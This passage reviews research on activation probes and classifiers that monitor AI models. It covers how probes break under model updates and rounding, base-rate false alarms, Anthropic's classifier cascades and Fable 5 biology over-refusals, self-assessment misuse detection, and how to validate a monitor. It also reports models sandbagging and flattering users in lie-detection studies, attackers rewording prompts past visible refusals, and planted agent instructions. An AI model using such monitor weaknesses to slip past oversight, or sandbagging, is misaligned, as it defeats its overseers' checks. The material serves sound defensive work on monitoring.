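In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four language models write training conversations for probes on Gemma 3 27B. Each probe targeted high-stakes situations, replies that could lead to physical harm, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty increased the number of training conversations from 10 to 590 and tested each probe on several kinds of conversation from other sources. For physical harm, most of the test sets paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt,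 so a probe that responded only to the prompt's topic would score at chance on them.

The table shows how many conversations a probe needed before doubling that number raised AUROC by at most 0.01. It also shows the median AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds, first with generated conversations and then with real ones.

| Target | Conversations needed | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real |
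|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 in most cases | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | at least 350 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of conversation, all three targets needed about the same small number of examples. They differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on another. A reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing without reason, by contradicting a document the user supplied, or by adding details the user didn't want. Training a probe to detect one of these failures helps it little with the others, so a builder has to include all of them in the training data.

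The choice of language model for writing the synthetic conversations had little effect on how many a probe needed. For instruction following, the information given to that model about the test conversations mattered much more. Probes trained on conversations written from only a definition of the target and an example reached an average AUROC of 0.71 after 590 of them. Probes trained on the test sources themselves reached 0.98, so the activations contained the necessary information, but training on the synthetic data did not produce probes that used it.

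None of the four writers was a model that Checkervarty monitored, so the experiment can't show how much on-policy data would have helped. Earlier work by Kirch and colleagues addressed this more directly and, according to Checkervarty, found that the effect of how the data is generated varies greatly between behaviours. The effect is largest when the label depends on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. Off-policy data should therefore be riskier for a deception probe than for one that detects, say, replies written as lists.

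Off-policy training sometimes works. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning transferred to the monitored model's own reasoning. The probes read a 128-number summary of all the activations so far, produced by a small network trained to make each summary help predict the next. This compression tends to discard details of individual words, which may be why it mattered less that the monitored model hadn't written the training text.

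On-policy data doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether lie detectors fail because they are trained on other models' lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, such as pretending to be bad at chess or agreeing with a user's mistake. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether their own replies were lies, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

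AUROC on the types in the training data rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Detectors transferred better between types that were similar on the surface. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

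These detectors are fine-tuned language models, so activation probes might behave differently. The labels were also a problem, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information. Still, the result agrees with Checkervarty's. Using the monitored model's own text removes one difference between training and use, but the builder still has to cover the different forms the target can take.

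### Updating the model but not the probe

Each of a probe's weights applies to one position in a particular model's activations. After a company updates the model, the same position may represent something slightly different, even if the model's answers hardly change.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it by training small sets of added weights, a common way to adapt a model with little compute. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training run.

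Quantization reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of combinations, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method. Fine-tuning also left AUROC below 0.70 in about one in seven combinations. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile.

New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there but represented differently. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels. The method runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But the criterion is based on AUROC, which doesn't measure whether the probe's threshold still works.

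Shire and Kim also tested the threshold in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026). They trained linear probes for harmful prompts on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with a later public version and measured the false positive rate on the same prompts. The 18 comparisons covered 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets.

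The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows the largest change in each direction.

| Update | False positive rate after the update, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to its instruction-trained version | about 15 times (1.0% to 15.1%) | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
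| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | about one-twentieth | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

A numerical example shows how the ranking can survive while the alarm rate changes. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu = -4$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. With a threshold $T$, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

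where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A threshold of −1.67 gives a rate of 1%. Now suppose an update changes every score $s$ to $1.2s + 1.8$. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But harmless prompts now have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and 13% of them exceed the old threshold.

Before scoring nine of the updates, Shire and Kim predicted that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores would explain the real probes' new false positive rates. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the rate estimated from these changes was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of cases. This fell to 77% in the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially. The estimate requires scores from the updated model, so it can't predict the effect of an update in advance.

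The overall count may exaggerate the risk for a company that already runs a chat model. Eight of the 10 large increases came from the first group of nine comparisons, in which all the original models were base models and most of the updates turned them into chat models. In the second group, most of the original models already followed instructions, and the rate changed by a factor of two or more in three of the nine comparisons. Four late training steps in that group changed the rate by less than 25%. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

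Safety training may be especially disruptive to probes. In one test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either safety examples or general instructions. At the worst-affected layer, the false positive rate rose to 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times after general training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. The test used one training run for each dataset.

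An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to choose the original threshold can fix this easily by running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. Doing so brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in each of the first nine comparisons. Detection doesn't necessarily return to its old level. In the Mistral example, it was 40% before the update and 35% with the new threshold. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will be wrong for the prompts users send.

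Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan proposed, was less reliable for this purpose. With one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons in each group. With another, it was off by that much in six of the nine comparisons in the first group and four of the nine in the second. Restoring the AUROC therefore doesn't show that the old threshold is usable.

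### Rounding errors and serving set-ups

Activations can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. Servers process several users' prompts in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. The number format also affects the result, because some formats keep fewer digits than others.

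In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri tested how often these differences change a probe's classification. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batches of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats. Khatri trained 768 probes with one set-up and ran them with others. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

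The table shows, for each token the probe read, how often the verdict on an example differed between two set-ups. The last two columns separate examples by whether the two set-ups generated the same tokens at the four positions Khatri checked.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
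| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding had little direct effect on the probes and affected them mainly by changing what the model wrote. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny error can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different. In the least precise number format, changing the batch size changed at least one of the first 20 tokens in a quarter of examples. In the most precise format, it changed none of the tokens checked and none of 201,960 verdicts.

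Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy figures. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so the errors nearly cancelled out and accuracy moved by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

These results are reassuring for an input monitor like Gemini's, since the prompt is the same in every set-up. With an output monitor, however, the same request can trigger an alarm one time and not the next. The verdicts should differ if one reply contains working malware and the other is a refusal. In Khatri's test, however, the correct label depended only on the prompt, so at least one of two conflicting verdicts had to be wrong.

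Safety monitors may be more sensitive to small errors than these probes. Telling spam from ordinary messages is fairly easy, so few examples lie close to the boundary. If a monitor's threshold is set for very few false alarms, many harmful prompts may score just above or below it, where a small error can change whether the monitor flags them. Khatri's batches were also small compared with those on commercial servers, which may use different methods of calculation.

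## False alarms and misses in production

Harmful requests make up a tiny share of live traffic, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor catches 43% of the harmful ones at a 1% false positive rate, like the best high-stakes probe from McKenzie and colleagues. It would raise 43 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 234 would be correct.

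At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the same traffic produces 500 false alarms. If the monitor still caught 43 harmful exchanges, about one alarm in 13 would be correct. In practice it would catch fewer, because the usual way to lower the false positive rate is to raise the threshold.

If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

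$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps $d$ at 43% and varies the other two.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Correct alarms at $f$ = 1% | Correct alarms at $f$ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 8% |

The top row resembles a typical research test set, in which about half the examples are harmful. A monitor whose flags are almost always correct on such a set can produce almost entirely false alarms on live traffic, even if both of its error rates stay the same.

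Whether 10,000 alarms per million exchanges is too many depends on what each alarm triggers. At two minutes each, human reviewers would need about 335 hours to read them. If every alarm led to a refusal, 9,999 harmless requests would go unanswered. If each alarm only sends the exchange to a second classifier, that classifier runs on 1% of the traffic and adds little compute. Anthropic chose this arrangement for its main defence against questions about weapons of mass destruction.

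### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic released in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report how a probe performed on a month of live traffic. The probe targets harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers had a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 score each training exchange, then trained the probe to reproduce those scores. Training on the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges didn't improve the probe.

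As described earlier, training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and puts most of the penalty on the highest averages. If $\bar{z}_t$ is the average ending at token $t$, $y$ the label of the exchange and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, the loss for an exchange of $n$ tokens is

$$L = \sum_{t=16}^{n} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{s=16}^{n} e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

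Suppose an exchange has three averaged scores, −4, −4 and 2, with weights of 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. If the exchange is harmful, the probe incurs almost no penalty for giving its harmless opening a low score. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the penalty falls on the passage with the highest score, the one that would cause a false alarm.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. In tests, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

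Earlier work at Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. The new probe, tested on Sonnet 4, came close to the performance of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small but complete language model. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe and the classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

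The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. It may respond partly to scientific subject matter or vocabulary, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test the cause.

### How the two scores combine

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the raw scores:

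$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 6 and the classifier's score stays the same, the final score is 1.5 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. Anything that raises the probe's score can therefore contribute to a refusal as well as to an escalation.

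Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the probe's escalations would not have led to a refusal. A probe acting alone at the same threshold would have refused about 5.5% of traffic.

### Two published refusal rates

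The ICLR abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives a refusal rate of 0.036% instead of 0.05%. The 0.036% figure describes an earlier cascade in which a small language model, not a probe, does the first screening. The fuller version of the paper compares four systems, and only the last uses a probe.

| System | Computation, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
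|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut computation to about an eighth of what the earlier cascade needed, but the refusal rate was slightly higher. The two cascades guarded different models, so the probe may not have caused the increase. These figures support the claim that probes reduce the computation needed for monitoring, but they provide no evidence that probes reduce false alarms.

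In its post about the system, Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the original classifiers. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, which comes from Anthropic's more recent version of the original design.

### What a refusal rate leaves open

The post also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all production queries. The paper's definition still puts a ceiling on false alarms. If $R$ is the overall refusal rate, then

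$$R = \pi d + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \le \frac{R}{1-\pi}$$

The system refuses 500 queries in a million, so when harmful queries are rare, its false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. If 100 of the million queries were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be false alarms and the rate would be 0.04%. If 500 were harmful and the system caught them all, there would be no false alarms.

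The ceiling does not show what caused the refusals. Five hundred students asking about chemical reactions, 500 novelists using alarming words and 500 people trying out jailbreaks would all produce the same 0.05%. Someone has to read the refused exchanges to tell these cases apart.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from people who study dangerous pathogens, and the system refuses half of their queries and nobody else's. The overall refusal rate is again 0.05%, but these researchers would find the model nearly useless for their work. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did, so an operator should measure the refusal rate for scientists separately.

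### From cyber probes to Fable 5

Anthropic extended its use of probes to cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, adding six probes for different forms of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a lower rate of excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models. That rate measures the model's own behavior, so it can't serve as a false positive rate for the probes.

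For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into three categories. "Prohibited uses", such as writing computer worms, rarely have a harmless purpose. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as developing exploits, which can do serious damage but also has legitimate uses. "Dual use" covers tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities, which people mostly do for harmless reasons.

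Distinguishing these categories makes sense because a monitor's precision depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a monitor detects 43% of malicious requests and flags 1% of benign ones. If half of all requests for a worm are malicious, 98% of its alarms on those requests are correct. If one in 100 requests to find vulnerabilities is malicious, the same error rates make 70% of the alarms false. An operator might therefore block flagged requests in the first category and only log those in the second.

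In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Safety classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When one fires, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse.

Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and warned that they would sometimes react to harmless requests. The classifiers diverted harmless questions in both mathematics and biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate for biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the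 safeguards.

In that post, Anthropic calls the classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems" and doesn't specify whether they read activations. The description could fit a separate language model or a cascade like the one that guards Sonnet 4.5. The Fable 5 episode is therefore evidence about a whole safeguard system, and the post doesn't include enough detail to attribute the false alarms to a probe.

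The main cause of the biology alarms is known. Anthropic had written the rules to cover the subject, so the classifiers reacted to it. A student asking how cells divide and a terrorist asking how to spread a disease both raised a subject that the rules covered. Better detection wouldn't have helped the student, because the classifier was flagging what it had been trained to flag.

### What users noticed

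In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reports that some users complained that the safeguards interrupted sessions in the middle of a task, and one joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. These reactions illustrate what a false alarm can look like to a user, but we can't tell from them how often one occurs, because people whose questions went through normally had no reason to post, and the joke may not describe a real exchange.

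When a false alarm sends a request to a fallback model, users can also easily mistake the result for a weak answer from the original model. In July, many users became convinced that Fable 5 itself had got worse. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights hadn't changed. A classifier had been sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

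Complaints are limited as evidence because users can't report an alarm that they don't know about. Fable 5, for instance, launched with a separate safeguard against using it to develop competing AI models, which Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed on his blog. The safeguard limits the model's effectiveness, for example by changing the prompt or by steering, without switching to another model or telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That estimate doesn't cover the biology or cyber classifiers.

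### The August update

In August, Anthropic changed the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, wrote new training data to match, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually get through.

If the new classifier still catches everything it should, then at least 85% of the old fallbacks in those tests were unnecessary under Anthropic's revised rules. But Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, without giving a detection rate. Some of the reduction in fallbacks could therefore be due to more misses.

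A relative reduction also leaves the absolute rate unknown. For example, the share of all requests that led to a biology fallback could have fallen from 2% to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%.

How many of the remaining fallbacks count as false alarms depends on the target. Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups.

| Type of request | Treatment after the update | False alarm if the target is... |
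|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | fallback | neither subject nor intent |
| Dual-use, such as virology or toxicology | fallback | malicious intent, when the user means no harm |
| Very probably harmless, but close to the boundary | fallback for a smaller range than before | dangerous subject matter or malicious intent |
| Clearly harmless | normal answer | no alarm |

Flagging a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is correct if the monitor's target is dual-use biology, but a false alarm if the target is malicious intent. A company could therefore report a very low false positive rate for a classifier that blocks every virologist. An attacker could send the same question, so Anthropic relies on information from outside the conversation, through a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

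### An accidental experiment with identical weights

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. paddo reports that the two have identical weights but different safeguards, and that in Anthropic's table of results for both, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

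This is better evidence than user complaints, because the model and the tasks stay the same while the safeguards change. It even allows a rough estimate of how many tasks the safeguards affected. If they affect a share $g$ of the tasks, and the success rate on those tasks falls from $s_1$ to $s_0$, the overall loss is

$$\Delta = g\,(s_1 - s_0) \le g$$

Ignoring random variation between runs, a loss of 5.1 percentage points therefore means that the safeguards affected at least 5.1% of tasks. If the fallback model's success rate on the affected tasks was 30 percentage points lower, the share of tasks affected would be $5.1/30$, or 17%.

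Ordinary sessions may trigger the safeguards much less often than benchmark tasks, which tend to be hard and to take many steps, because a monitor can raise an alarm at each step. The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the harmless tasks caused the alarms. Commands that search a network or change file permissions occur in both system administration and break-ins, so the monitor could be responding to the wording, the subject or the actions.

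False alarms may also weaken security. According to paddo, the Fable 5.1 system card shows that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If those tests included instructions that a third party plants in a file or web page, a false alarm can move a harmless user to a model that is easier to hijack.

### Misses that testers find

Misses are harder to count than false alarms. An operator can find false alarms by reading a sample of the alarms, but the harmful exchanges that raised no alarm are scattered among millions of harmless ones. One way to estimate misses is to pay people to attack the system.

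Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of them. To count, an answer had to score at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Testers found one such vulnerability in the system with the probe, in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This was the lowest rate of the four systems tested. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions.

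One success is too few to estimate a precise rate. If vulnerabilities are treated as independent random events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The guarded model also differed between tests, and the questions and bounties changed during testing. The result is good evidence that the cheaper system isn't much worse, but it doesn't show that the probe reduced misses.

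The number of misses found also depends on who is looking for them. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. More recently, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission for all 24 combinations of question and biological weapons classifier, within 24 to 48 hours each.

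### When the monitor is switched off

A miss can also happen when no monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that disabled the biological weapons classifiers for contractors until April 2026. The setting also turned off logging, so reviewers had no record of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during that time.

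To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors who were testing the model with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

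The numbers again show that few alarms point to a real threat when harm is rare. They don't rule out misuse, since the search could only find what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous. The episode also shows that an accurate classifier offers no protection on traffic it never receives, and no test of the classifier itself would detect this failure.

### Misuse that other methods had not found

Developers can find misses without waiting for an accident by searching the same traffic with a different method. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, which Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude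 refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

Self-assessment produces text that the model writes, so it isn't an activation monitor, but it saves computation for a similar reason. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

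Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 at a 1% false positive rate. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so a harmful conversation that neither flags doesn't count as a miss. If the false positive rate relies on the same classifier, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm.

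Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the method helped expose a group that used Claude to write automation scripts for online scams in which scammers first win their victims' trust.

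These discoveries show that the earlier safeguards missed a lot, but they don't show that a probe scored the conversations wrongly. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks isn't designed to flag scams or child abuse. There may have been no monitor for that kind of misuse, or the existing monitors may have acted on single exchanges and not on patterns across an account.

Self-assessment seems to depend less than probes do on having training examples of each kind of harm. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or all examples of financial fraud from the assessment training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80–90% or more. Checkervarty's probes often did much worse on kinds of conversation missing from their training data. The two studies used different models and targets, so a fair comparison would have to train a probe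 and a self-assessor on the same examples.

The method's detection rate also depends heavily on model size. Across four sizes, detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. A small model may not be capable enough to recognise its own misuse. If so, a separate, larger monitor would work better.

Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks. When Anthropic used it to stop conversations as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker learns immediately that an attempt has failed and can reword it until it works. Any probe that causes a visible refusal or fallback gives attackers the same information, though the size of the effect may differ.

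Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Grouping reduces the base-rate problem. If each harmless exchange has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 harmless exchanges has an 18% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. An account with 20 harmful exchanges would almost certainly raise at least three flags, even at a detection rate of 43%.

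False alarms in production are not independent, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions resemble a poisoner's could trigger several flags a day. Grouping flags by user would move the toxicologist towards the top of the review list, where a person has to decide whether the work is legitimate.

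## How to validate a monitor before relying on it

Before a monitor starts refusing requests or sending accounts to a safety team, its operator should know how much the evidence for it supports. Gao separates three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. A probe can read information about the target from the activations. A high AUROC on new cases is enough to support this.
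2. The probe detects something that a text-only monitor misses. It has to beat a capable rival that reads the same text at the same moment, by more than chance would explain.
3. The alarm works. With a threshold chosen in advance, false alarms have to stay within a stated limit on new cases, and the monitor has to catch enough of the harmful ones.

Gao distinguishes claims of representation accessibility, restricted predictive value and alarm-policy validity. Many probe studies report just an AUROC, which supports only the first claim, that the information is readable from the model's activations.

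### Eight things to settle first

A company that offers a coding agent might want a probe to flag tasks that would help with a cyberattack. According to Gao, a test of this probe has no definite meaning until the company settles eight things.

| What to settle | Meaning | Choice for the imagined probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | what an alarm is supposed to indicate | requests that security experts would label as help with an attack, under written rules |
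| Observability | the information a text-only rival may use | the whole conversation so far, including tool outputs |
| Identity | which cases count as the same one | all rewordings of a request, and all tasks from one account |
| Timing | when the monitor computes its score | after each user message, before the reply |
| Unit | what the company counts errors over | whole tasks |
| Comparator | the rival to beat | a word-count classifier and a small language model |
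| Calibration | the data and rule that set the threshold | recent harmless tasks that played no part in training |
| Cost | what the monitor and its alarms use up | computation, review time and interrupted work |

The target here is the content of the request, since no probe can distinguish a tester from an intruder who sends the same text. The other choices keep the comparison fair. For example, a probe has an advantage over a baseline that receives only the latest message, because the activations it uses depend on the whole conversation.

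Validation should include checking whether test requests also appear in the training data, because a probe may perform well on those requests but not on new ones. In one benchmark, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests did. When Gao repeated the comparison without them, adding activations still raised the detection rate from 62% to 71%, at a threshold intended to give a 5% false alarm rate.

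### From messages to tasks

The company counts errors per task because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a task. If each of a task's $n$ harmless messages independently has a probability $p$ of setting off the alarm, the monitor stays silent on all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per message and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% in a ten-message task and 64% in a 20-message task. Keeping false alarms to 1% of ten-message tasks would require a rate of about 0.1% per message.

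Messages in the same task are rarely independent. If the probe reacts to a network scanner that the user is writing, it may flag all ten messages of that task and none in most others, and the rate per task is then still 5%. At the other extreme, the alarms never fall in the same task, and the rate is 50%. In general,

$$p \le P(\text{at least one alarm}) \le \min(1, np)$$

Testing more separate messages can't narrow this range. The company has to run the probe on whole tasks, for example by using the highest score in each task as the task's score.

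### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of harmless tasks will set off the alarm. The most cautious threshold it can take from its data is the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks, so that only scores above it set off the alarm.

This threshold is too low only if more than 5% of all harmless tasks score above it. For that to happen, the sample must have missed the top-scoring 5% of harmless tasks entirely. Each sampled task misses that group with probability 0.95, so all $m$ miss it with probability $0.95^m$. This is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59, so the company needs at least 59. For a limit $\alpha$ and an accepted risk of error $\delta$, the requirement is

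$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. With 59 tasks, one unusually high harmless score can push the threshold above the scores of most attacks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For the 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest harmless score with 100 cases, or the twelfth-highest with 372.

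The tasks must also be independent and come from the same population as live traffic. Ten messages from one task count as one example. The guarantee covers the average over all tasks, so false alarms could still be much more common for a group such as security testers. The company can check that group separately if it has enough harmless tasks from it.

### Four monitors at fixed thresholds

Gao applied these rules to four monitors. The table compares monitors that use only text with those that use both text and activations, at thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

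| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, combined | Detection, text only | Detection, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 0.96 | 38% | 64% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.93 | 61% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 0.80 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two rows. The refusal result is more convincing because its text-only baseline included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The baseline for high-stakes messages used only words, so a better text-only method might have closed the gap. At the 10% limit, the gain on high-stakes messages was small enough to be due to chance. Gao had set a standard in advance of catching 80% of cases at both limits, and neither monitor met it.

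The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent reads emails, files and other material that an attacker may have altered. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each task ten times and carried out the planted instructions at least once in 38 tasks. The probe mentioned earlier is a secondary monitor that averages activations over the whole request and ranks single attempts. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but caught none of the 38 at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

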